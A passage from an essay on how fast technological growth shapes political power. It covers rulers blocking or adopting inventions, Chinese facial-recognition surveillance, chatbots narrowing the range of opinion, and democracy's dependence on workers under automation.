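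The difference between being rich and getting richer becomes important when growth is much faster than any on record. In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, Treisman (2015) found that high income favours democracy in the medium run, but that faster growth helps the current ruler survive in the short run. Rapid growth pleases the public and raises government revenue immediately, whereas the schools, independent newspapers and confident middle class that favour democracy take years to develop. Indonesia's President Suharto looked secure in 1996, after income had tripled under his rule. Protesters forced him out in 1998, after the Asian financial crisis ended the boom.

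South Korea took 26 years to multiply its income by five and a half, and most of the students who marched in 1987 had been born after Park's coup. At 30% growth a year, the same increase would take six and a half years. That is shorter than the ten to twenty years over which Treisman finds a strong effect, and than many dictators' time in office. A ruler could therefore get the full political benefit of the boom, and spend the proceeds on staying in power, before society had changed enough to resist. The new wealth might also change society less if machines produced it with few workers, since much of modernisation theory depends on rulers needing educated people to produce wealth.

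Rapid growth does not seem dangerous to democracies, at least at the speeds seen so far. Przeworski and Limongi found that democracies growing at more than 5% a year ended less often than slower ones, at 1.3% a year against 1.7%, which counts against Lipset's fear that fast industrialisation would breed extremism. Democracies were much more likely to end after incomes fell or stagnated, with 5.2% ending in the following year. Dictatorships also ended less often when their economies grew, at 1.8% a year against 2.6%, although that gap is small enough to be chance. In these data, growth tended to protect whichever kind of government a country already had. If that also holds for much faster growth, the effect of acceleration on freedom will depend heavily on what kind of government a country has when it begins.

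## Rulers and new technology: railways in tsarist Russia, facial recognition in China

Governments can influence how growth affects them by banning a new technology, building it themselves or buying it for the police. In the early nineteenth century, Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to allow a steam railway, "lest revolution might come into the country". In the 2010s, Chinese police forces signed thousands of contracts for facial-recognition systems. Each side in the dispute about the speed of technological progress can cite real inventions in its support, so it helps to know why rulers feared some and bought others.

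### Why rulers block inventions that would make them richer

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that a ruler may block a new technology that would enrich the whole country, and so increase tax revenue, if the ruler expects it to make them easier to replace. They call this the political replacement effect. New industries may enrich a rival class, which can spend its money on gaining power. They can also make unrest harder to predict. A ruler who knows which provinces are rebellious can station the army there, but after an economic upheaval has created losers in unexpected places, the army has to cover the whole country. The winners cannot win the ruler's consent by promising compensation, because nobody could make them keep the promise once the ruler had lost power.

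In their model, the new technology costs nothing and multiplies output by α. The ruler adopts it if

α · *p*<sub>new</sub> ≥ *p*<sub>old</sub>

where *p*<sub>new</sub> is the ruler's chance of staying in power with the technology and *p*<sub>old</sub> is the chance without it. Both depend on μ, the ruler's advantage over challengers. The advantage is larger by a factor γ if the ruler blocks the technology. But blocking also gives citizens a reason to want someone else, since a successor would introduce the technology and raise output. The two chances are therefore

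*p*<sub>new</sub> = ½ + μ and *p*<sub>old</sub> = ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

with each limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the technology raises output by 10% (α = 1.1) and halves the ruler's advantage (γ = 2).

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of staying in power with the technology | Chance without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | Adopt |
| 0.35 | 85% | 100% | Block |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Adopt |

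A weak ruler cannot safely deny people growth, and a very secure one can collect the extra revenue without risk. A ruler in between is worse off allowing growth, because it replaces a guaranteed hold on power with an 85% chance of keeping power and collecting 10% more revenue.

A foreign enemy can change that ruler's mind. Suppose a neighbour would have a 20% chance of conquering the country if it stayed backward but only a 12% chance if it modernised. Adopting the technology is now worth 1.1 × 0.85 × 0.88, or about 0.82, and blocking it is worth 0.80, so the ruler adopts it despite still expecting trouble at home.

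### Railways

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some countries industrialised long before others. British landowners dominated politics in the early nineteenth century, faced no severe threat to their position and did not resist industry. Prussian landowners at first distrusted railways but came to accept them in the 1850s as they allied with industrialists. The German constitution of 1871 gave Prussia 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, which let its landowners stop most laws that would have hurt them.

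Tsar Nicholas I of Russia came to the throne in 1825 and immediately had to put down a revolt by army officers. Russian landowners lived off the labour of serfs and had a great deal to lose from change. The government feared that factories would concentrate discontented workers in the cities and that railways would help them move around. Holding back industry left Russia further behind Britain. In the estimates that Acemoglu and Robinson use, which set British industrial output per head in 1900 at 100, Russia rose only from 6 in 1800 to 8 in 1860, while Britain rose from 16 to 64.

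They also write that Russia built only one railway line during Nicholas's reign, but it built at least two. A short line from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo opened in 1837, and the line from St Petersburg to Moscow, which Nicholas ordered against his finance minister's advice, opened in 1851. He seems to have wanted a few railways that served the state and to have been wary of the rest.

After Britain, France and their allies defeated Russia in the Crimean War in 1856, Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs and started building railways on a large scale. *Imperial Russia was doing fine without the Soviets*, an essay on the Progress Forum, summarises the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's view that the state then took the place of private enterprise. It built and owned railways, guaranteed loans to private lines and reserved equipment contracts for domestic firms.

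The earlier fears turned out to be reasonable. In October 1905 a railway workers' strike spread across the empire and forced Nicholas II to promise an elected parliament. But within months the government sent troops along the Trans-Siberian Railway to retake towns from rebels. The monarchy lasted until 1917, about sixty years after the Crimean defeat, so if railways undermined it, they did so slowly.

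Acemoglu and Robinson call their readings of history speculative, and their theory is hard to test. It predicts that both very weak and very secure rulers will adopt new technology, so it can fit almost any history unless someone measures rulers' security independently. In 1848 revolution broke out in Berlin and Vienna but not in St Petersburg, which weakens the argument that Nicholas blocked industry because he was less secure than Prussia's rulers. The economist Vladimir Shchukin notes a simpler explanation, that landowners might have opposed industry because it reduced the rent from their land. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that landowners who were sure of keeping power could have taxed the new industries to make up the loss, and that British landowners accepted industry even though it lowered land values.

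### Printing, guns and farming

Printing is probably the best-known case of an invention that broke a powerful institution's monopoly. After the Catholic Church burned the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus in 1415, his followers held out in Bohemia but won few converts elsewhere. Martin Luther began his protest a century later, after the press was invented. According to *What is an Incunabulum?*, the press spread to more than 200 European cities within a few decades of its invention, and output grew from about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years to almost 200 million in the next century. Printers across Germany copied Luther's pamphlets faster than the Church could answer them.

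Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, estimated that having at least one press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Cities with a press may have been more likely to turn Protestant anyway, for instance because more people there could read, so he used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg had invented the European press, to isolate the effect of printing. Cities near Mainz tended to get presses earlier, for reasons that had little to do with their residents' religious views. The method would mislead if nearness to Mainz encouraged Protestantism in some other way, such as through Germany's division into hundreds of small states whose princes could shelter a heretic. The effect may also have been partly specific to Germany. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that printed books were crucial to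 Luther's success but doubt that the same was true in other countries.

The Reformation did little for personal freedom at first. Under a settlement of 1555, each German prince chose between Catholicism and Lutheranism, and subjects who disagreed had to conform or leave. But the Reformation widened long-run options, because western Europe now had several competing churches instead of one.

Rulers could delay printing. The Ottoman sultans quickly adopted gunpowder weapons but did not permit printing in Turkish until the 1720s. The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argued in 2012 that guns strengthened the sultan's army, while printing would have weakened the religious scholars whose approval made his rule legitimate.

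Portuguese traders introduced guns to Japan in 1543, and a peasant with brief training could use one to kill a samurai who had practised since childhood. The Tokugawa family won Japan's civil wars and in 1603 founded a military government, the shogunate, which restricted gunmaking to licensed workshops and controlled who owned guns. Japanese gunsmiths made few improvements to them for two centuries. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which made this famous as a case of a country abandoning a technology, exaggerated. The historian David Howell has shown that villagers kept large numbers of guns, with official permission, to scare wild boar away from their crops.

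The Tokugawa shogunate ruled Japan for more than 250 years. An American fleet sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853 with weapons Japan could not match, and the shogunate fell fifteen years later. Foreign pressure forced Japan to industrialise but did not determine who benefited. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the new government stripped the great lords of their power, left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the state, and adopted a Prussian-style constitution that kept the oligarchs in charge. If the Tokugawa had ruled the whole world, there would have been no foreign fleet. If technology had also reached maturity, with nothing left to invent, even a rival would not have had better ships.

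Farming, by contrast, helped to create rulers. In *The Origin of the State* (2022), the economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue that it did so because some crops were easy for others to take, rather than because farmers grew a surplus that elites could live off, which is the traditional explanation. Wheat ripens all at once and keeps for years, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry it away. Farmers can leave cassava in the ground until they want to eat it, and it rots soon after they dig it up. They found that growing cereals led to more hierarchy, whereas more productive land had no similar effect.

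The first states appeared thousands of years after the first farms, so no early farmer could have foreseen them. The hierarchies that grew up around grain lasted, in one form or another, for millennia. Farming favoured rulers, and it is the only one of these cases whose effect is known over anything close to the timescale of macrostrategy.

### How facial recognition helps the Chinese state

The most detailed evidence of an authoritarian government benefiting from AI is in *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They asked whether facial recognition helps Chinese authorities suppress unrest, and whether police spending on it helps the companies that make it.

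Beraja and colleagues identified 9,267 instances of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a database compiled by software that scans news reports. They then matched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, listed in a finance ministry database, with 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and found 28,023 contracts with police forces and other public security agencies. One police department in Heilongjiang province wanted a system covering at least 30 million people. To measure innovation, the researchers counted the new products and major upgrades that companies had to enter in an official software register.

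When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) was one standard deviation higher, the security agencies there bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that officials were mostly reacting to it.

Some hidden local problem might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest that depended on the weather. Rain or thunder can keep people off the streets, but it should not otherwise affect what the police buy months later. Weather matters only when people are ready to protest, so they used an algorithm to combine 18 weather measures with data on whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. However, the algorithm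 splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was only 0.24, so the lower figures are safer.

Agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol.

It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most AI where they expect the most trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how prefectures responded to weather that favoured unrest. Where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. A larger combined stock of AI and cameras cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce unrest either, so the result is probably not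 just due to well-run local governments that like new technology.

This result matters most for entrenchment, but it is also the least certain. In two of the four main versions of the test, the estimate just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Although the weather was random, the police's choice of where to install the systems was not. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats. The data also include only events that were reported in the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the pattern is similar for protests, demands and threats.

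The companies benefited too. Beraja and colleagues followed firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-average recent unrest. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten (49%) more software products than they otherwise would have, about five of them for commercial customers. Firms whose first contract came from a different public body in an equally restless prefecture gained much less, so having the government as a customer does not fully explain the benefit. Police contracts probably helped more because they come with data, such as street video, that firms can use to train their algorithms. The contracts also made firms between 3 and 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large change in an industry where few companies export.

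Repression and innovation can therefore support each other, at least for a time. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. They studied only facial-recognition companies, so their results would not show whether police demand drew engineers away from other research.

### Repression at home and sales abroad

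Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. Dictators have trouble identifying their most determined opponents, because people hide their views when honesty is dangerous. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that dictators compensate by providing schools, welfare and other services to everyone, so that moderate critics have less reason to join the radicals. Once a government can identify the radicals, it can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else.

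Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China approved in 2001. It began with population databases and internet monitoring and later added street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties with and without it. Counties with the system spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and spent less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods. Growth has widened personal freedom in China, but it may have come with a technology that gives officials less reason to share the proceeds.

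China also sells surveillance technology abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, including 250 by Chinese firms and 215 by American firms. Among the hundred largest economies, established democracies bought more, averaging 18 deals each, compared with between 8 and 9 for autocracies and weak democracies. But autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China, especially in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, their chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Their imports of American surveillance AI and of other advanced technology showed no such pattern.

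Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest saw their elections decline more in quality. Established democracies that bought it showed no clear decline. Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control, since the same governments also imported more Chinese weapons. Of the 21 countries that imported the most surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported the least. If the imports had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine.

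### Protests that succeeded anyway

Surveillance has not made protest hopeless, even in China. In November 2022, after an apartment fire in Urumqi caused deaths that many people blamed on lockdown barriers, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities demanded an end to the zero-Covid policy. The government abandoned most of it within two weeks, though the policy was already failing to contain the virus. Police used phone data and cameras to trace protesters. The protesters got much of what they wanted, but they did not threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

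Serbia's government has installed Huawei cameras in Belgrade, and its police have used spyware against activists. Even so, after a railway station canopy collapsed and killed 16 people, huge student-led protests forced the prime minister to resign in January 2025. President Aleksandar Vučić, who held most of the power, stayed in office.

Protesters have brought down governments in Bangladesh (August 2024), Nepal (September 2025) and Madagascar (October 2025). Bangladesh's government had bought phone-interception equipment and shut down the internet. Nepal's helped start the protests by banning 26 social media platforms a few days before it fell. Soldiers decided the outcome in at least two countries. Bangladeshi commanders were unwilling to keep firing on crowds, and an elite army unit in Madagascar joined the protesters. None of these governments had a surveillance system close to China's,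 so their fall is weak evidence about what protesters could achieve against one.

Theory also gives reasons to expect surveillance to backfire sometimes. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong presents a model in which a government uses surveillance to learn about its opponents and about whether the status quo is worth defending. Citizens expect a well-informed government to repress more, which can frighten them into silence. But if they also have access to public information, surveillance can enable them to coordinate and so increase dissent. By this reasoning, a government benefits most from surveillance when it also controls the news.

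### What makes an invention help or hurt rulers

A technology's political effect depends largely on who can use it. A sixteenth-century printer needed a workshop and some capital, and could set up in the next town if the authorities expelled him. Facial recognition needs cameras on every street, photographs of the whole population and the power to arrest someone after a match, all of which governments have. Protesters in Belarus used similar software in 2020 to identify masked riot police, but they could not arrest the officers they identified. In Russia, railways were useful to both the government and its opponents, which helps explain why their political effect was mixed and took so long. It also matters whether a technology makes things easier to find and seize, as grain farming did with wealth and digital records do with information about people.

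It also matters whether the technology replaces the people a ruler depends on. Chinese police departments with AI hired fewer officers, so software has probably taken over some of the surveillance, though it has not taken over the rest of the work. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe a system that combines digital technology with grassroots organisations, which rely on local people to watch their neighbours. As long as a government needs people to knock on doors and fire on crowds, those people can refuse, as soldiers did in Bangladesh and Madagascar. A technology that removed the need for them would be far more dangerous than facial recognition.

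Rival states can force a ruler to accept inventions he would prefer to block, as Russia and Japan found. Faster progress should strengthen this pressure, because a country that refuses new technology falls dangerously behind within years instead of generations. The Tokugawa could hardly repeat their policy today. But the same pressure pushes governments to adopt surveillance and weapons, and rulers can still choose among technologies. China embraced the internet while blocking many foreign websites. Rivalry therefore makes technology in general harder to stop, but it does not ensure that the liberating kinds spread fastest.

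Faster technological progress also gives rulers and their opponents less time to learn. The Church took decades to censor printed books effectively, while Chinese police were buying facial recognition within a few years of it becoming accurate enough to use. If governments now adapt faster than their critics, the historical cases make new technology look more liberating than it will be in future. Any such advantage might not last, since the early internet caught many governments by surprise.

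The evidence from China covers a few years and measures how often unrest reached the news, so it doesn't show that surveillance can keep a regime in power for centuries. Suppose surveillance cut the yearly chance that a dictatorship ends by a quarter, in line with its estimated effect on unrest. Among the richer dictatorships in Przeworski and Limongi's data, that chance would fall from 5.7% to 4.3%, and the average regime would last 23 years instead of 18. For the average to reach 10,000 years, the yearly chance would have to fall to 0.01%. Surveillance has improved since 2020 and may well have larger effects now, but a reduction that large would probably also require preventing regimes from ending in ways other than unrest.

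## Chatbots and the range of human ideas

Surveillance can stop people from acting on unpopular ideas, but a regime or belief system would be even more secure if hardly anyone had such ideas. Chatbots might narrow the range of ideas without any government intending it, because huge numbers of people now get answers from a few similar systems.

The concern is a feedback loop. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text people have written and from their ratings of its answers. People ask it for advice and adopt some of the views it expresses. Those views then shape their own writing and ratings, which developers use to train the next model.

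Whether this loop shrinks a minority view depends on how often the chatbot expresses it. Suppose 30% of people hold a minority view, and each time a new model comes out, a random fifth of the population adopts whichever view the chatbot gives them. If the chatbot expresses each view as often as people hold it, the minority stays at about 30%. But if it expresses the minority view only half as often as people hold it, the minority shrinks by a tenth with each model. In the last column of the table, 2% of the majority also switch to the minority view between models for their own reasons.

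| New models so far | Chatbot reflects opinion accurately | Chatbot underplays the minority view | Chatbot underplays it, but some people switch independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| 5 | 30% | 18% | 24% |
| 10 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 20 | 30% | 4% | 18% |

When people can switch views independently, the minority levels off at about 17%, where as many people join it as leave. A view can survive even a strong tilt towards popular opinion if people keep arriving at it on their own.

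### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that the loop will eventually lead a population to confident false beliefs that are hard to change. In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. The people repeatedly measure it, with some random error each time. They combine their own results with the AI's estimate, giving more weight to whichever seems more certain, and the AI combines everyone's estimates in the same way. The AI discounts each person's certainty by a factor λ<sub>1</sub>, and each person discounts the AI's by a factor λ<sub>2</sub>, where a factor of 1 means no discount.

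The mistake in this arrangement is that people treat the AI as an independent source when it has learned from them. They therefore count their own evidence twice and pass the inflated result back to the AI. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain not to settle on the true value if

(*N* − 1) · λ<sub>1</sub> · λ<sub>2</sub> > 1

and is certain to reach it otherwise. The left-hand side is what happens to confidence on one trip around the loop. If everyone becomes one unit more confident, the AI becomes (*N* − 1)·λ<sub>1</sub> units more confident, and each person who consults it then gains λ<sub>2</sub> times that amount. When the product is below 1, the echo dies away and new measurements settle the question. When it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence only accumulates steadily, so early errors drown out later measurements. With 100 people and one AI, discount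 factors just above 0.1 are enough.

Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so having millions of users doesn't necessarily meet that condition. If the AI simply averaged its users' views, λ<sub>1</sub> would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the product would equal λ<sub>2</sub>, so there would be no collapse unless people trusted the AI more than its stated certainty justified. The theorem also doesn't establish how far from the truth the group ends up, and the error might be small. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

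Qiu and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with opinions in ordinary language by having 100 AI agents, all running on the small model GPT-4.1-Nano, discuss four topics from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring sooner. In each round the agents consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had summarised all their opinions. On every topic the group converged near one end of the scale of opinion. On the Ginsburg question, agents who began in two opposed camps had almost all reached the same extreme view after 200 rounds. However, the agents received no new evidence and were told how much to trust the authority, so the result is weak evidence about people.

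### What happened in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also studied WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They removed conversations that looked automated, extracted the concepts people mentioned or implied, and grouped more than five million of them into a tree, with narrow concepts under broader ones. Their main diversity score is close to 1 if two concepts picked at random are usually on distant branches, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

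Diversity on these subjects fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5, so the overall trend does not clearly support the hypothesis. The better evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a new model version. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on those dates would suggest the new version was responsible. On the main score, diversity turned downwards after all three switches that Qiu and colleagues could study. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, though, several alternative scores showed no significant fall, and one suggested a rise.

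They then looked at the most active 1% of users, adjusting for the date, the language and each user's habits. With each additional version, diversity fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation on the main score, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Two of the five other scores fell significantly, by a similar amount. The remaining three also fell, but by amounts that chance could easily explain.

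Even a well-established fall could have several causes. A new version may be better at certain tasks, which would change what people use it for without changing what they believe. Users may also have moved specialised work between the two models. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap. Above all, the scores measure what people typed into a chatbot, which is a poor guide to the range of opinions they hold elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies could run most easily.

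Qiu had earlier led work on how to train AI without freezing present-day morality. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century to build 18 language models, two for each century, as stand-ins for people of the time. They set three tests for training methods. The first measures whether an AI keeps up as values change, and the second whether it anticipates later values. The third lets the AI and the simulated people influence each other, then measures whether the people's values still move in the direction that history took. The scoring treats later values as better, which is reasonable for the abolition of slavery but would also reward an AI for predicting a moral decline.

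### How alike different models' answers are

Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that people mostly cannot escape one model's habits by asking another. If they could, the loop would be weaker. The researchers asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, with time as a river or as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Jiang and colleagues had measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions. Almost any two relevant answers would look similar by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, and found that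 20–32% of these passed the threshold for convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. In new answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and many rarer ideas also appeared. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, gave 23 models 390 open-ended prompts, in 13 languages, that human volunteers had already answered. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, two answers from different people scored 0.657 on average, two from different models 0.750, and two from the same model 0.857. Using different models therefore recovers a little over half of the variety lost by relying on one model instead of many people. Each prompt had only about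 three human answers, and the models' answers were about four times as long. Shortening the models' answers barely changed the gap between one model and many people, but Davey and colleagues did not repeat this check for different models.

Ziliang Qiu, Renfen Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared models released from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures, including meaning, vocabulary and layout. Individual models became more repetitive on most of the measures that changed, while different models grew further apart on most of them. However, the models differed most in wording and presentation, and the overall meaning of their responses became more similar. Differences in style would do little to widen the range of ideas if the models all gave the same advice.

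### Has AI narrowed science?

Science is a good place to look for narrowing because researchers publish what they work on. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. Batches of papers that used AI covered a range 4.63% narrower than batches that did not. Papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that researchers were concentrating on popular work without building on one another's results.

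Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI works best with plentiful data, so it draws scientists to questions that already have it. This mechanism is different from the feedback loop, and most of their evidence predates chatbots. The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't measure a fall in the range of science as a whole. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so they could hardly have narrowed the rest of science by that much.

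Later studies of whole fields have not found a general narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The diversity of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the fall began years before ChatGPT, as the field turned to deep learning. An apparent fall in biomedical research came largely from journals adding standard passages about licences and authors' roles, which made papers look more alike.

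Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found that among 775,323 mostly biomedical researchers, the share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025. Papers also became more evenly spread across topics. Researchers whose writing showed more signs of AI moved between fields more, but this was already true before 2022, so AI may not be the cause.

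AI can also open up neglected subjects by supplying data they lacked. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15–40% relative to proteins that already had one. Drug developers have not yet made a similar shift. The change in basic research is nearly the reverse of what Hao and colleagues feared, although it depended on someone building a tool that covered both obscure and well-studied proteins.

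Research might narrow if scientists relied on AI agents for their ideas, even if it does not narrow today, when they use AI mainly as an assistant. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas using five models. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas and stayed closer to the literature the agents started from.

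### A narrowing that people can still reverse

A fall in diversity can also mean that people have learned something. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which personalised conversations with AI substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect persisted when the researchers disclosed that the AI was trying to persuade, and when they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts and arguments. If millions of people gave up the same false belief in this way, opinion would become more uniform but people could still respond to new evidence, which is close to the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues predict.

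None of the falls in diversity measured so far is lock-in, meaning an event that makes far fewer long-run outcomes likely. Qiu and colleagues treat lost diversity as only an early sign of lock-in. Their data cover about a year, and people can still recover variety. Users can switch to another model or write a better prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Developers can retrain their models, and old books still contain the arguments that chatbots leave out.

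Science had narrowed its range of ideas and recovered before AI. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) describes how Cambridge mathematicians dismissed a theory of how wings produce lift, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1894. British scientists eventually accepted it because a rival German school had developed similar ideas and used them successfully in aircraft design. If both groups had learned the subject from the same source, acceptance might have taken much longer.

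Recovery therefore depends on some people continuing to learn independently. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a model by Collins and colleagues of a population that can copy an AI with little effort or learn with more. Easy copying brings the group no lasting benefit, because too few people gather new knowledge, unless people relearn for themselves whenever the AI's answer fails. This safeguard works only if people notice the failures, and while they would soon notice a bad recipe, they might never notice a mistaken moral view.

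People could also produce less independent knowledge. In a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), AI gives people such good personal advice that they stop doing the work that adds to shared knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of that model, cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on the programming site Stack Overflow as partial evidence for it, but notes that the result depends on how readily people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured, and on the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge itself.

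Faster progress could strengthen the loop by leaving less time for independent thought between releases. In the earlier example, suppose developers released models twice as often and each still persuaded a fifth of the population, but people changed their minds independently at the same yearly rate. Only about 1% of the majority would switch to the minority view between releases, and the minority would level off at about 9% instead of 17%. But faster progress might also weaken the loop if models come to learn more from experiments and mathematical proof and less from what their users already believe. Such models could correct a popular mistake about proteins, but it is less clear what they could test a popular moral belief against.

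## States that no longer depend on their workers

A wide range of ideas does little for freedom if people with unpopular ideas cannot influence their government. Over the past two centuries, ordinary people have gained much of their influence through their work. Governments needed them to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and had to bargain with them because they might refuse.

The dependence theory of democracy holds that rulers shared power partly because they depended on people's work. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, rulers would no longer have that reason. Growth seems to have strengthened citizens against the state in South Korea and Taiwan, but it would then stop doing so, even if the economy grew faster than ever.

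### Why rulers needed their people

Ben Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) starts from another theory by Acemoglu and Robinson, the economists who explained why the tsars feared railways. In this theory, elites resist democracy because voters may take their wealth, and they give way when they fear voters less or fear revolt more. Industrialisation had both effects. Landowners had good reason to fear poor voters, because peasants can divide an estate and go on farming it. Factory owners had less to fear, because a car factory can't be usefully divided and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. They also gained from tax-funded schools, which gave them better workers. Refusing reform also became more dangerous, because workers lived close together in cities, armies enlisted millions of them, and a strike in one industry could halt several others.

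Full automation would reverse most of this. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, and machines could break up a crowd. Educating the public would no longer make owners richer. Owners would also have more to fear from voters, since most people would live on benefits and could vote to take an automated company's profits without discouraging anyone from working. Garfinkel compares the present to a valley between industrialisation and automation, where democracy can flourish for a while.

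He adds that democracy was rare for about 5,000 years after the first states appeared and has been common for only about 200. Other trends of that length have reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe. On certain assumptions, he estimates about an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now.

Power-sharing is older than factories and does not require them. In Democracy Paradox's *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), the political scientist David Stasavage says that early forms of democracy, such as that of the Huron people of North America, arose independently in many societies. But in his explanation, rulers still depended on their people. Without a bureaucracy, they could not find out what people produced, or collect a share of it, unless those people cooperated.

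A rival explanation puts less weight on workers. According to Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?*, forms of government tend to spread when the states that practise them are powerful. Democracy spread among Greek cities when Athens was strong, and across much of the world when the United States and its allies won the Cold War. If this explanation is right, democracy's future may depend less on automation than on which countries lead in AI.

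### A choice, an incentive or a drift

In Garfinkel's version, elites decide whether to keep sharing power, and those who valued democracy for its own sake could keep it. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that good intentions would not be enough. They think large organisations look after people who bring them money or threaten their power. A government that depends on taxes gains from schools and fair courts, because educated people with secure property produce more. Once most revenue comes from AI, these investments stop paying for themselves. A government that still wanted to give everyone an income might fall behind rivals that spent the money on data centres.

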